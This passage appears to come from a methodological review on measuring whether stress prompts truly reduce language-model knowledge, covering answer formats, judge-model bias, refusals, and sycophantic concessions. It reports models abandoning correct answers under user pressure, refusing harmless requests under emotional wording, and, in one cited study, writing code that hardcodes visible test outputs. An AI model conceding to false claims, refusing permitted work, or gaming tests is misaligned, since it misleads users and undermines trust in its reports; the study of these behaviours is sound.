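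The other benchmarks limit the claim further. Strict marking of MATH was already stable, because the program simplified expressions and checked whether they were mathematically equivalent. GPQA is much harder for Gemma 2, and even when people marked the answers, only 52% of the sampled questions kept the same mark under every template. The model's answers to the rest really changed between right and wrong, though its average could stay steady because gains and losses cancelled out.

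All twelve templates were ordinary paraphrases, without threats, insults or false claims. The experiment shows that strict marking can create a large drop unrelated to knowledge. An investigator has to test whether marking explains the drop under a particular stress prompt by using the responses to that prompt.

### The right decision in the wrong format

A program that needs valid JSON will discard a correct answer if a bracket is missing. In the 2026 workshop paper *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury measured the decision and the format separately. They asked eight open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 news excerpts into four categories. Each reply had to be a JSON object with the category, a supporting quotation of 5 to 10 words, and a list of three phrases copied from the text. Every model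 answered the base prompt and each of its three paraphrases three times.

Qwen2.5 7B met every requirement in 50.3% of its replies to the base prompt, but in only 0.7% of its replies to one paraphrase. Yet it chose the same category under both prompts for 94.1% of the excerpts. For an article about golf's Ryder Cup, for example, it correctly chose "Sports" both times, but under the paraphrase it wrote the three phrases without the brackets that make them a list. A marker that required valid output would have scored the model near zero under the paraphrase, even though it could still do the task.

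Even the base reply to that article breaks a rule, because its quotation, "Riley proves he belongs", has four words instead of five. Some format failures therefore have little to do with the task. The 150-token limit may have caused others, but Maiti and Chowdhury don't say how many replies it cut off.

Not every model kept its decision. Olmo 3 7B chose the same category as under the base prompt for only 20–35% of the excerpts. It was hardly more consistent when the prompt stayed the same, choosing the same category in all three runs for 34% of the excerpts. Maiti and Chowdhury measured whether categories matched, not whether they were correct, so a model that repeated the same mistake would also score highly.

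### When the format changes the computation

The format affects how a program reads an answer, and it may also affect how the model reaches one. A model computes each token from the text before it, so reasoning written after the answer can't help produce it.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, saw this happen with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They asked it to join the last letters of several words, using a setting that guarantees valid JSON. In every response the model filled in the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before working through the problem. Re-marking cannot recover the lost marks, because the answers themselves were wrong.

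Tam and colleagues also found lower scores on the GSM8K arithmetic problems when they specified the JSON fields in the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76.0% in plain text and 49.3% in JSON across nine prompt variations. Only 0.13% of its JSON responses were unreadable, so unreadable responses don't explain the difference. They probably explain much of Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 86.5% to 23.4%, since 60% of its responses were unreadable. JSON sometimes improved scores on classification tasks, and Tam and colleagues suggest that the restricted format prevented errors in selecting an option.

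Later experiments disagree about how common the reasoning loss is and what causes it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested two possible causes separately. The prompt may ask for a format, and the software may also enforce it by blocking every token that would break the format's grammar. Across six open models and four formats, asking alone lowered accuracy on mathematics, science and logic problems by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy stayed at about 56–57%, compared with 61.5% for free text.

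Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when Lee and colleagues asked for a format without enforcing it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite split between the effects of asking and enforcing for three open models. On 200 GSM8K problems, asking for JSON lowered scores only slightly or even raised them, while enforcing it lowered them by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

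Problem difficulty may explain some of this disagreement. Qwen3 8B, which appears in both experiments, lost about 9 points on Lee and colleagues' competition problems when they only asked for JSON. Fan found a similar pattern in four closed models. JSON changed their scores by at most 4 points on GSM8K, but GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% on competition problems. Fan also cites a causal analysis by other researchers that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

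Fan's JSON instructions were over 20 times as long as the plain ones, so he added a control with similarly detailed instructions that let the model answer in prose. GPT-4o mini scored 53.7% with this control. The longer instructions therefore account for about 9 of the 28 points it lost, and the JSON format for the other 19. None of the model's responses reached the length limit, and raising the limit improved the score by only 2 points, so truncation wasn't the cause.

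For Haiku 4.5, the same comparison is misleading. The model scored 80.7% with the prose control and 52.5% with JSON, but the JSON score rose to 84.0% with the larger limit, so truncation caused most of the apparent damage to reasoning. Fan's claim that strong models are unaffected is also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with the detailed JSON format in one batch and 60% and 63% in later ones. Fan blames changes in the provider's service, but the results can't confirm that.

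Fan argues that a model still has the mathematical knowledge but can't access it while also producing JSON. When GPT-4o mini solved the problem in prose and then converted its solution to JSON, its score rose from 37% to 57%, close to the 60% it reached without JSON. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the loss by asking for the answer in one call and the formatting in another. Both results show that the models could solve the problems, but they don't establish that retrieval had failed, because a model may also do worse when the format leads it to write out less of its working. In Lee and colleagues' data, 71% of the formatted responses were shorter than the free ones, and correct answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most. Of 81 answers that Fan's models lost under JSON, he attributed 30 to missing reasoning and 22 to arithmetic errors.

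The safest way to test stress prompts is to let the model answer freely and convert the answer to the scoring format later, in a fresh context without the stressful text. If a fixed format is unavoidable, the neutral prompt should use the same one. Investigators should also check whether the stress prompt made the model give its answer before its working, because this change in form could lower the score by changing the computation.

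### Marking both conditions alike

Fair re-marking requires the same rules for the neutral and the stressful responses. The neutral responses contain formatting errors too, so recovering correct answers only from the stressful ones would make the drop in score look smaller than it is. If some responses were truncated, the investigator should raise the length limit for both conditions and run all the questions again.

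The difference between the strict and semantic results then gives the part of the drop that comes from form:

drop due to form = drop under strict marking − drop under semantic marking.

In an invented example, strict marking gives 80% with the neutral prompt and 65% with the stress prompt, a drop of 15 points. Semantic marking gives 83% and 80%, a drop of 3 points. The form of the answers accounts for 12 of the 15 points, and only the other 3 need a different explanation. This calculation assumes that both markers read the same written responses, so it doesn't apply if the strict score comes from option-label likelihoods.

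The marker, whether a person or a judge model, shouldn't know which prompt produced a response, because a marker who expects threats to do harm may read an unclear answer less generously. The investigator should shuffle the responses and give the marker only the response, the reference answer and the question without the stressful text. Some responses will still reveal their condition, for instance by apologizing for an earlier mistake. To avoid this, the investigator can replace each response with just its final answer, but should check a sample of these extracts against the originals.

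Lee and colleagues used a related check when they suspected that a judge model was marking text down for its LaTeX (a typesetting language) formatting rather than for poor writing. They removed the LaTeX commands and had the judge mark both versions. The scores hardly changed, so the writing itself had become worse.

Before looking at the results, the investigator needs a rule for scoring responses that name two options. "I first thought of the Stone Roses, but it was Oasis" commits to one answer and should count as correct. "Oasis or the Stone Roses" doesn't commit to either, although a text search for "Oasis" would accept it. Hua and colleagues told their student markers to score ambiguous answers as wrong. That rule is consistent, but a stress prompt may make a model hedge more often, and the rule would make this look like a loss of knowledge. Recording ambiguous answers separately avoids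 the problem.

A careful program can replace the judge when the answers have a predictable form. Hua and colleagues got stable results from rule-based marking of MATH, but Lee and colleagues found that a similar program missed correct answers to the same kind of problem, which exaggerated the loss. Lee's team had asked for answers in four different formats, and the program couldn't always read the markup. Rules that work for neutral responses may also fail if stress changes the layout.

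### What judge models get wrong

A judge model is itself sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items that people had already labelled. Each judge saw an item under two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" It also saw one instruction twice without any change. The effect of the wording is then

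Δ = agreement between wordings − agreement between identical prompts.

Subtracting the second term prevents a judge's ordinary inconsistency from counting as sensitivity to wording.

When the judges decided whether statements were true, Δ averaged −5.7 percentage points. Llama 3 8B, for example, gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time when the prompt was identical and 88.4% when it was reworded. When the judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, Δ averaged −18.1 points, but it shrank to −7.4 when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the scale to high and low. An investigator should therefore ask a judge only whether an answer is right or wrong, and use the same wording every time.

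Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. When 25 judges assessed factual statements using only their own knowledge, with no reference answer, the most accurate, Gemini 3.7 Flash, judged 96.0% of them correctly, and four judges fell below 75%. Judging is easier with the correct answer supplied, and Hua and colleagues' judge, which had it, agreed closely with their student markers. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.92 over all six benchmarks. NarrativeQA asks for short answers about a story, and some of these are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. On that benchmark κ was only 0.67, but the students agreed little better among themselves (0.69 on a similar measure).

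Judges can also fail to give a verdict. In one of Bellibatlu and colleagues' tasks, which used passages about COVID-19, a Claude Sonnet model declined about a quarter of the requests. If a judge declines to mark a response because it contains hostile language, the investigator should mark it by hand instead of counting it as wrong. How the judge is run can also affect its consistency. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its factual verdicts every time when each item was sent to it directly, but only 91% of the time when an agent program sent the items in batches of fifty.

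Bellibatlu and colleagues cite earlier findings that judges tend to mark leniently and to pick the first response when comparing two. Marking each response separately against a reference avoids the order bias but not the leniency.

People should therefore mark a random sample from each condition, as well as the responses on which the strict and semantic markers disagree. The random samples show how often the judge errs. Let *p* be the true share of correct answers, *r* the probability that the judge rejects a correct one, and *a* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The score it reports is

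score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

If the judge's error rates *r* and *a* are the same in both conditions, a real drop is multiplied by 1 − *r* − *a*, which shrinks it slightly. The greater danger is that the rates differ between conditions. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly under both prompts, and the judge accepts 6% of wrong answers. With the neutral prompt, the judge rejects 4% of correct answers and reports a score of 78%. With the stress prompt, the model surrounds its answers with apologies, and the judge rejects 14% of correct ones. The reported score is then 70%, and the 8-point drop comes entirely from the judge's errors.

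A sample of 100 correct answers from each condition would be enough to notice the problem in this invented example, because the difference between 4% and 14% would have a standard error of about 4 points. Noticing a smaller difference in the judge's error rate would require a larger sample, and a sample from only one condition couldn't reveal any difference.

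## Separating refusal, hedging and agreement from inability

After a fair grader has credited every correct answer, the remaining lost points come from replies that don't contain one. The model may have refused, hedged, agreed with a wrong answer from the user or made its own mistake. None of these replies shows by itself whether the model could have retrieved the correct answer, but counting each kind separately narrows the possible explanations.

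### Coverage and accuracy

Coverage is the share of questions on which the model commits to an answer. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. If a model answers *A* of *N* questions and gets *C* right,

coverage = A / N

selective accuracy = C / A

overall accuracy = C / N = coverage × selective accuracy.

Overall accuracy combines coverage (the share of questions answered) with selective accuracy (the share of those answers that are correct), so the same drop can have different causes. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions under a neutral prompt and gets 81 right, but gets only 54 right under a stress prompt. If it answered 60 questions under stress, its selective accuracy is still 90%, and the whole drop comes from answering fewer questions. If it answered 90, its coverage hasn't changed and its selective accuracy has fallen to 60%.

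Selective accuracy can mislead too, because models don't decline questions at random. For example, a model might answer 95% of 60 easy questions and half of 40 hard ones correctly, for an overall score of 77%. If it declines all the hard questions under stress and its accuracy on the easy ones falls to 80%, its selective accuracy rises from 77% to 80%, even though it does worse on the questions it still answers. Comparing only the questions it answered under both prompts shows the fall from 95% to 80%.

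When refusals are dropped before scoring, models that refuse different prompts are scored on different questions, and the accuracy figures don't show this. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after training for a warmer style, and dropped refusals before scoring most tasks. It reports that on 14,000 medical exam prompts, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters refused 633 times before the training and 50 times after it. The warm version therefore answered 583 more prompts, and if those were hard, they lowered its accuracy. They make up about 4% of the test, so they could explain a gap of a few points but not a large one.

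### Refusals under emotional wording

Emotional wording can make a model answer fewer requests, even when they are harmless. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) took 512 harmful and harmless requests from four safety benchmarks and put a first-person emotional statement before each, leaving the request itself unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B refused 17.2% of the harmless requests without the emotional statement and 21.4% with it. Qwen3 8B refused 6.3% of the plain harmless requests and a larger share of the emotional ones.

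Some of these requests come from collections designed to provoke needless refusals, so the effect on ordinary quiz questions may be smaller. The added statements also expressed the user's feelings and did not threaten or insult the model. In one of Miao and colleagues' examples, the model responds to the emotional version with reassurance and never does the task. A program that detects refusals by searching for "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" could count that reply as a wrong answer, making a loss of coverage look like a loss of accuracy.

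Miao and colleagues also found a direction in the models' activations that separates refusals from compliance, and the emotional versions shifted the activations towards refusal. When the researchers reversed the shift in a set of refusal-related features, Llama's refusal rate fell from 21.4% to 18.8%. Pushing the activations in a random direction lowered the rate nearly as much, to 19.5%, though the random push also made the model comply with more harmful requests. The intervention is therefore only weak evidence that this shift caused the extra refusals.

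Coverage also changes with wording with no emotional content. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents that answer questions with a search tool, and varied the one-line notice the tool gave when it declined to return results. On questions the searchable material couldn't answer, two models abstained 79.5% of the time on average after a bare notice, 83.7% after one with an explanation and 92.5% after one with a directive.

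### Requiring an answer

If a model declines to answer more often under stress, an investigator can run a forced-answer test, which keeps the stress prompt and adds an instruction to choose one option. If the model then answers as accurately as it does under the neutral prompt, it had access to the answers it withheld.

Instructions that force an answer reduce refusals. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to classify texts while playing people of various backgrounds. They compared prompts that allowed an explanation, prompts that demanded only a label, and prompts that also said the model had to pick one of the options. Models refused more often when the format was open-ended, but the choice of model mattered far more. When the task was to judge whether a text was offensive, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Llama 3.2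 3B refused 0.1% of the time. The forced-answer test is therefore useful for some models but adds little for those that rarely refuse.

Some forced answers will be right by luck. Assume that a model knows a share *s* of the questions it had declined and guesses at random among *k* options on the rest. Its accuracy *a* on those questions when forced, and the share it knew, are

a = s + (1 − s)/k

s = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

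If a model declines 40 four-option questions and gets 22 right when forced, *a* is 0.55 and *s* is 0.40. About 16 of the correct answers probably came from knowledge and the other six from guessing. The estimate is too high if the model can rule out some options without knowing the answer. Free-form questions reduce this problem because a model is unlikely to produce "Oasis" by chance.

The other weakness is the added instruction, which may change more than the model's willingness to answer. Like Kumar's order to answer every question, it rules out the correct response to unanswerable questions. If it also restricts the answer to a label, the model can't write out its reasoning first. The investigator should therefore use only answerable questions, let the model reason before it chooses, and add the same instruction to the neutral prompt.

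Testing the model with neutral and stress prompts, both when it can decline and when it must choose an answer, gives four scores. Suppose a model that can decline gets 80% with the neutral prompt and 60% with the stress prompt. When it must choose, it gets 83% with the neutral prompt. If it also gets about 83% with the stress prompt when it must choose, it had been declining questions it could answer. If it gets only 66%, refusals explain little of the drop, and either the model can't retrieve the answers under stress or the stress prompt shifts its choices toward other answers.

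A forced-answer test can't distinguish agreement from inability when the stress prompt contains a wrong answer. A model that has to choose between Oasis and the Stone Roses may pick the Stone Roses, the wrong answer, because the user insists on it. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison with cases in which the user is right.

### Telling a correction from a mistake

A model that never changes its answer resists every false claim but also ignores every valid correction. Counting only how often a model gives in to a user who is wrong can't distinguish this stubbornness from good judgment. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty, uses two rates. Here the hit rate *H* is how often the model concedes when the user is right, and the false-alarm rate *F* is how often it concedes when the user is wrong.

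The theory assumes that each challenge produces some level of conviction that the user is right, and the model concedes when this level exceeds a threshold. Conviction varies across questions, following one bell curve when the user is right and another, centered lower, when the user is wrong. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The distance between their centers is the sensitivity, *d*′, and the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the centers is the criterion, *c*.

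To compute these from the two rates, let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. If the midpoint is at zero, the centers are at −*d*′/2 and +*d*′/2. The share of each curve above the threshold then gives

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

z(H) = d′/2 − c.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives the sensitivity, and adding them gives the criterion:

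d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A model that accepts 84% of valid corrections and 16% of invalid ones has a *d*′ of about 2 and a *c* of 0. One that accepts 98% and 50% also has a *d*′ of about 2, but its *c* is about −1. The second model distinguishes valid from invalid corrections as well as the first, but accepts both more readily.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, applied this method to seven models. They asked each model about 1,860 questions in law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics four times, and kept only those it answered the same way every time. This gave them up to 150 questions that the model consistently got right and up to 150 that it consistently got wrong. A simulated user then used identical wording to argue for a wrong answer to the first set and the correct answer to the second. The user disagreed plainly,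 claimed authority ("I'm a board-certified specialist in this exact area"), repeated the demand, or cited a textbook. A concession counted only if the model fully adopted the user's answer, so hedges and refusals did not raise the concession rate for either set.

| Model | Pressure | F (%) | H (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | Authority | 5.3 | 55.5 | 1.72 | 0.73 |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | Persistence | 21.3 | 82.8 | 1.72 | −0.07 |
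| GPT-6 Luna | Authority | 6.7 | 60.8 | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Persistence | 24.7 | 82.6 | 1.61 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Plain disagreement | 55.3 | 79.1 | 0.68 | −0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Citation | 97.3 | 92.7 | −0.45 | −1.66 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Plain disagreement | 52.7 | 83.0 | 0.89 | −0.51 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Citation | 78.0 | 86.4 | 0.32 | −0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Authority | 97.3 | 98.6 | 0.23 | −2.00 |

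For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Pro under authority pressure, z(0.555) is 0.14 and z(0.053) is −1.62, a difference of about 1.75. The published *d*′ is 1.724 because Basta and colleagues slightly adjusted the rates to avoid zeros and ones, for which z is infinite. Under persistence, where the user keeps repeating the demand, *d*′ is again 1.724, but *c* falls from 0.725 to −0.074. The model gave up four times as many correct answers as under authority pressure, but it also accepted many more valid corrections. Its ability to tell these from invalid ones shows no decline, so the increase in abandoned correct answers does not by itself show that repetition damaged its knowledge.

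The *d*′ values match exactly partly by luck, since each has a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.1. Repetition also lasted up to five turns and the claims of authority only three, so some of the change in *c* may come from the extra chances to concede. Despite both problems, the main point holds that a model can abandon more correct answers without becoming measurably worse at judging the user's claims.

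### Where the pattern breaks down

GPT-6 Luna shows much the same pattern, but other models don't. Compared with plain disagreement, citations reliably reduced *d*′ in DeepSeek-V3.2 and all three sizes of Ministral, a family of small models from Mistral. The cited books were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones had an extra clue. These four models still became worse at telling valid corrections from invalid ones. Llama 3.3 70B conceded almost every time, whether or not the user was right, so its responses varied too little to estimate *d*′.

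A lower *d*′ suggests lost knowledge more strongly than a lower *c* does, because a model has to check an answer to judge whether the user is right, but a change in strategy can also lower *d*′. Suppose a model accepts 5% of invalid corrections and 55% of valid ones, and a citation then makes it agree without checking in half of all conversations. It now accepts 52.5% of invalid corrections and 77.5% of valid ones, and *d*′ drops from about 1.8 to 0.7, although the model can check answers as well as before. A lower *c* with a steady *d*′ is good evidence that the model changed how it answers, but a lower *d*′ could mean either that or lost knowledge.

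In the neutral condition, where the user only asked the model to double-check its answer, GPT-6 Luna Pro's *d*′ was 0.69, far below its value under pressure. This difference doesn't show that pressure improved the model's judgment. A request to double-check proposes no answer, so the model has to find the correct one by itself, on questions it has just got wrong four times. This is much harder than recognizing the correct answer when the user names it. The neutral estimate is also fragile because the model changed a correct answer in only 0.7% of these conversations. GPT-6 Luna never did, so its neutral *d*′ of 0.86 could be calculated only by adjusting for zero rates. Testing how pressure affects *d*′ requires a calm prompt that proposes the same answer.

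Basta and colleagues tried to make models more resistant by adding an instruction to treat insistence and claimed expertise as a reason to re-check an answer, and to change it only if the check supported the change. Under authority pressure, Llama's rate of conceding to a wrong user fell from 97% to 11%, but its rate of accepting valid corrections also fell, from 99% to 38%. A test in which the user is always wrong would show only the first drop, which would look like a recovery of lost knowledge. For GPT-6 Luna, the instruction reduced both rates without a reliable gain in *d*′ under any kind of pressure.

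### Giving in without knowing the answer

Signal detection compares questions the model can answer with questions it can't. Another approach is to find out which problems the model can solve, then measure how often it gives in on those. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to compare thirteen kinds of pressure, giving 200 items to eight models with extended reasoning switched off. The user asked a question, then pushed one answer for three turns in fixed wording. Twelve conditions added a sentence, such as "I feel hopeless about this" or a claim to have studied the subject for twenty years, and the thirteenth added nothing.

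Models ended up adopting the pushed answer in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition. The rate was 15.9% with claims of expertise, 17.4% with claims that everyone agreed, 9.1% with an ultimatum to agree or admit to not caring, and 14.9% with despair. The four emotional conditions averaged 13.2%. When Yang and colleagues matched conversations by model and item, emotional wording lowered adoption by 3.2 points. Mild emotional wording therefore added nothing to the effect of repeating a claim, but the experiment can't show what happens under threats or without a push, because every condition pushed an answer and none used stronger emotion.

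None of these averages measures knowledge. In more than half the cases where a model adopted the user's view, the question was a personal choice, such as whether to wind down with a warm bath or a slow walk, where agreeing isn't an error. Models endorsed the user's preference on such questions 77.0% of the time, but gave in 1.3% of the time on facts with a known answer, such as the boiling point of water.

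This last figure seems to conflict with the high rates of capitulation that Dutta and colleagues and Basta and colleagues measured, but the studies used different models and questions. Yang and colleagues used simple facts and mostly larger models than Dutta's, while many of Basta's questions came from graduate-level exams. Their logic puzzles suggest that difficulty accounts for part of the gap. For each puzzle, a program computed the smallest number of clues needed to refute the wrong answer being pushed. For example, the clue that the Swede lives in the white house is enough to refute the claim that the Swede's house is red. Refuting other claims requires combining 16 clues. Models adopted 6.4% of the wrong answers that one clue could refute and 48.0% of those that took 12 or 16 clues to refute.

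To separate agreement from inability, Yang and colleagues checked how each model had answered the same puzzle in the other twelve conditions, before any pressure. They classed a puzzle as solvable for that model if at least 80% of those answers were right, and as unsolvable if at most 20% were. On the harder questions, models gave in to pressure in 11 of 310 conversations about solvable puzzles (3.5%) and 114 of 321 about unsolvable ones (35.5%). Most of these concessions were therefore on puzzles the model couldn't solve, and only the small 3.5% rate is relevant to whether pressure makes models abandon what they know.

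Results with extended reasoning support the same interpretation. At its maximum reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1% of the hard puzzle questions before any pressure, up from 24.4% without reasoning, and the rate at which it adopted wrong answers under pressure fell from 12.5% to zero. Claude Sonnet 5 also stopped adopting wrong answers on these puzzles, but the comparison excludes some of its longest replies because they exceeded the length limit.

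A model that rarely gives in to pressure doesn't necessarily know the answer. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of the systems of linear equations before the pressure began, yet it had adopted the user's wrong solution by the end of only 1.2% of those conversations. A model can reject the user's wrong answer and still give a different wrong answer or none at all, so investigators need to record its final answer as well as whether it agreed.

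### Pressure on tasks without a correct answer

Some experiments on pressure use tasks with no correct or agreed solution, so they can show changes in behavior but can't measure a loss of knowledge. Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model from Alibaba, four programming tasks with impossible constraints. One was to compute the exact sum of a list of any length in constant time, without loops, although a program has to read every number to compute the sum. An honest reply would say that the constraint can't be met.

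Each conversation had three turns. The user gave the task and some visible test cases, then reported the test results in one of eight framings, and finally asked for an answer. Usman ran each framing 20 times, five per task, and searched the final replies for words that suggested a shortcut, such as "hardcod" or "visible tests", and words that admitted the problem, such as "impossible".

| Framing | Message | Shortcut words | Admission | Passed all visible tests |
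|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | No honest general solution exists | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Curiosity | Why is the constraint impossible? | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Encouragement | Good work, and honesty is right here | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Shame | Others solved similar problems | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Approval | Senior leaders are watching | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Threat | Failure ends the project; only visible tests count now | 2 | 2 | 9 |
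| Urgency | The system is down | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Pressure | A narrow shortcut is acceptable | 11 | 0 | 8 |

Usman's "pressure" framing had by far the largest effect on shortcut words, but it explicitly allowed a shortcut, so Usman concludes that permission matters more than stress in general. Urgency and threat are closer to pure stress, but with only 20 runs per framing, a difference of two or three cases against none could easily be chance. The calm framing isn't neutral, because it states that no honest solution exists.

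The word search can also mislabel responses, because the "pressure" message contains two phrases that count as shortcut words, "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut". A model that only repeated the message would be counted as taking a shortcut. Running the code gives more direct evidence. In three of the 20 "pressure" runs, the program passed every visible test but failed a hidden one, as it would if the model had written the expected outputs into it. Under approval, nine programs passed all the visible and hidden tests, presumably by ignoring the constraint, which the word search didn't detect.

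In a separate run with the model's 2B version, admissions fell from 15 of 20 under the calm framing to 2 of 20 under "pressure". The two messages gave the model different information about what the user would accept, and either could have changed the reply without affecting the model's understanding of the problem.

*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) tested models on 1,200 workplace scenarios in which a company rule conflicts with a business goal. The model could follow the rule, break it, or escalate the decision to a superior. In one scenario, a large customer threatens to leave unless the company builds a feature that its rules forbid. GPT-5 escalated 31.3% of cases without added pressure and 54.0% to 72.0% with it, depending on the kind of pressure.

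Seven people judged each scenario, and their agreement was barely better than chance (Krippendorff's α was 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). Kawarada and colleagues therefore set no correct answer, so the rise in escalation can't count as a loss of accuracy. Escalating more often may even be sensible, because the added text often changed the situation. For example, when an executive privately authorises an exception, an employee has a new reason to ask for a formal decision. If a factual test let models decline questions in a similar way, and they did so more often under stress, coverage would fall.

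## Removing the pressure and asking again

To test whether a model merely gave in to pressure, an investigator can remove the pressure and ask the question again. If the model answers "Oasis" in a fresh context, its weights still store the answer. But this test is very easy to pass, because the weights haven't changed and the input is almost the same as the one the model answered correctly before the pressure.

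Some experiments are designed so that removing the pressure must restore the original answers. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) measured the probabilities that seven open models assigned to the options of multiple-choice questions, before and after a user argued for a wrong option. One attempted remedy deleted the whole argument, which left a prompt identical to the original. Because the scoring involved no sampling, the probabilities had to return to their original values, and every model passed on both benchmarks.

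If a model fails a question under a stressful prompt, answering it correctly in a fresh context confirms that the model has stored the knowledge. But we learn little about whether it could access that knowledge under stress, because the stress is gone. Similarly, a student who goes blank in an exam and recites the answer at home has clearly learned it, but we can't tell from this whether she could have recalled it in the exam room.

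A failure in a fresh context can also be misleading, because a small change in wording may cause it. Dutta and colleagues added the sentence "Answer independently from your own knowledge" to their fresh prompts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, failed on eight questions in this form, so the researchers reran each question three times with the sentence and three times without it. The strict grader accepted all 24 answers to the bare questions and none of the 24 answers to the longer prompts, although neither version contained pressure. Three of the original eight answers marked wrong were the correct full-sentence answers mentioned earlier. The fresh prompt should therefore be identical to the one the model answered before the pressure.

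A more informative test keeps the stressful conversation in the context and asks the question again. If the model now answers correctly, it can still retrieve the answer despite the earlier pressure. If it fails in that conversation but succeeds in a fresh context, something in the conversation caused the failure, perhaps by blocking retrieval or by making the model keep agreeing with the user. If it fails in both, its original correct answer may have been luck.

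### The early "Are you sure?" experiments

Early experiments on contradiction usually did not include either of these tests. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2023) gave ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, seven classification tasks and challenged each answer with one of five phrases. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. The size of the drop depended heavily on the phrase. It was 7 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 23 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

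All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell because 88% of its first answers were right, so it had many more right answers to change. This pattern suggests that the models' replies still depended on their knowledge, but the experiment can't show whether a model that had abandoned a right answer could still produce it. Each conversation ended once the model had confirmed or changed its answer, and Laban and colleagues didn't repeat the question in a fresh context.

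Newer models appear to change their answers less often, although the tasks differ. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4–11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15–34% when given an explicit false claim. OpenAI's o3, the strongest reasoning model in the paper's single-turn tests, still gave up a correct answer in 18% of trials when the user made a false claim.

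### Branching from the moment a model gives way

Dutta and colleagues designed their method, Knowledge Answer Divergence, to find out what happens after a model gives in to pressure. Once the model has answered a question correctly in both wordings, the user argues for one wrong answer, first contradicting the model, then claiming to be certain, then insisting, and finally citing a trusted reference. As soon as the model adopts that answer, the program saves the conversation and starts several separate continuations from the saved copy, so that none can influence another.

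Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B gave in to pressure from the user on 300 questions. It answered 24 of them correctly (8.0%) when a new message in the same conversation told it to set aside the user's claims, and 267 (89.0%) when it was asked in a fresh context.

The two requests differed in wording as well as history, so these figures don't establish that pressure had blocked access to four-fifths of the answers. The fresh request repeated the question, whereas the request with the history only referred to "the original factual question". Other models showed smaller gaps or none. Qwen 3.5 4B, a small Alibaba model, answered 185 of 199 questions correctly with the history and 194 without it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B did better with the history, answering 62 of 62 correctly compared with 54 in a fresh context, partly because of the wording problem described above.

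Dutta and colleagues therefore ran a stricter comparison on conversations from a separate set of questions. Every condition ended with the same question and the same instruction to disregard earlier claims, and only the history differed. In one condition, the model saw the full conversation. In another, it saw only the original question and its own correct answer. In the neutral history condition, it saw the question and the reply "I have noted the question". In the fresh context condition, it saw no history. The table shows the number of correct answers.

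| Model | Conversations | Full history | Correct first exchange | Neutral history | Fresh context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B | 46 | 16 | 32 | 42 | 41 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 31 | 27 | 31 | 30 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 34 | 30 | 34 | 33 | 32 |

The difference between the full and the neutral history remained highly significant for Llama after correction for multiple tests. For Qwen and DeepSeek, it was only three answers and was not significant after correction. Both models had answered about 87% of the questions correctly with all the pressure in the context, so a reset could do little to improve their scores.

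Even Llama answered about a third of the questions with the full history, compared with 8% in the original experiment, though the questions were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Technical details may also have affected the result, since an earlier run on the same 46 conversations gave only 7 correct answers with the full history. Dutta and colleagues could not fully reconstruct the conditions of that earlier run. Repeated requests within the later run always produced identical output, so repeating them would not have revealed the difference between runs.

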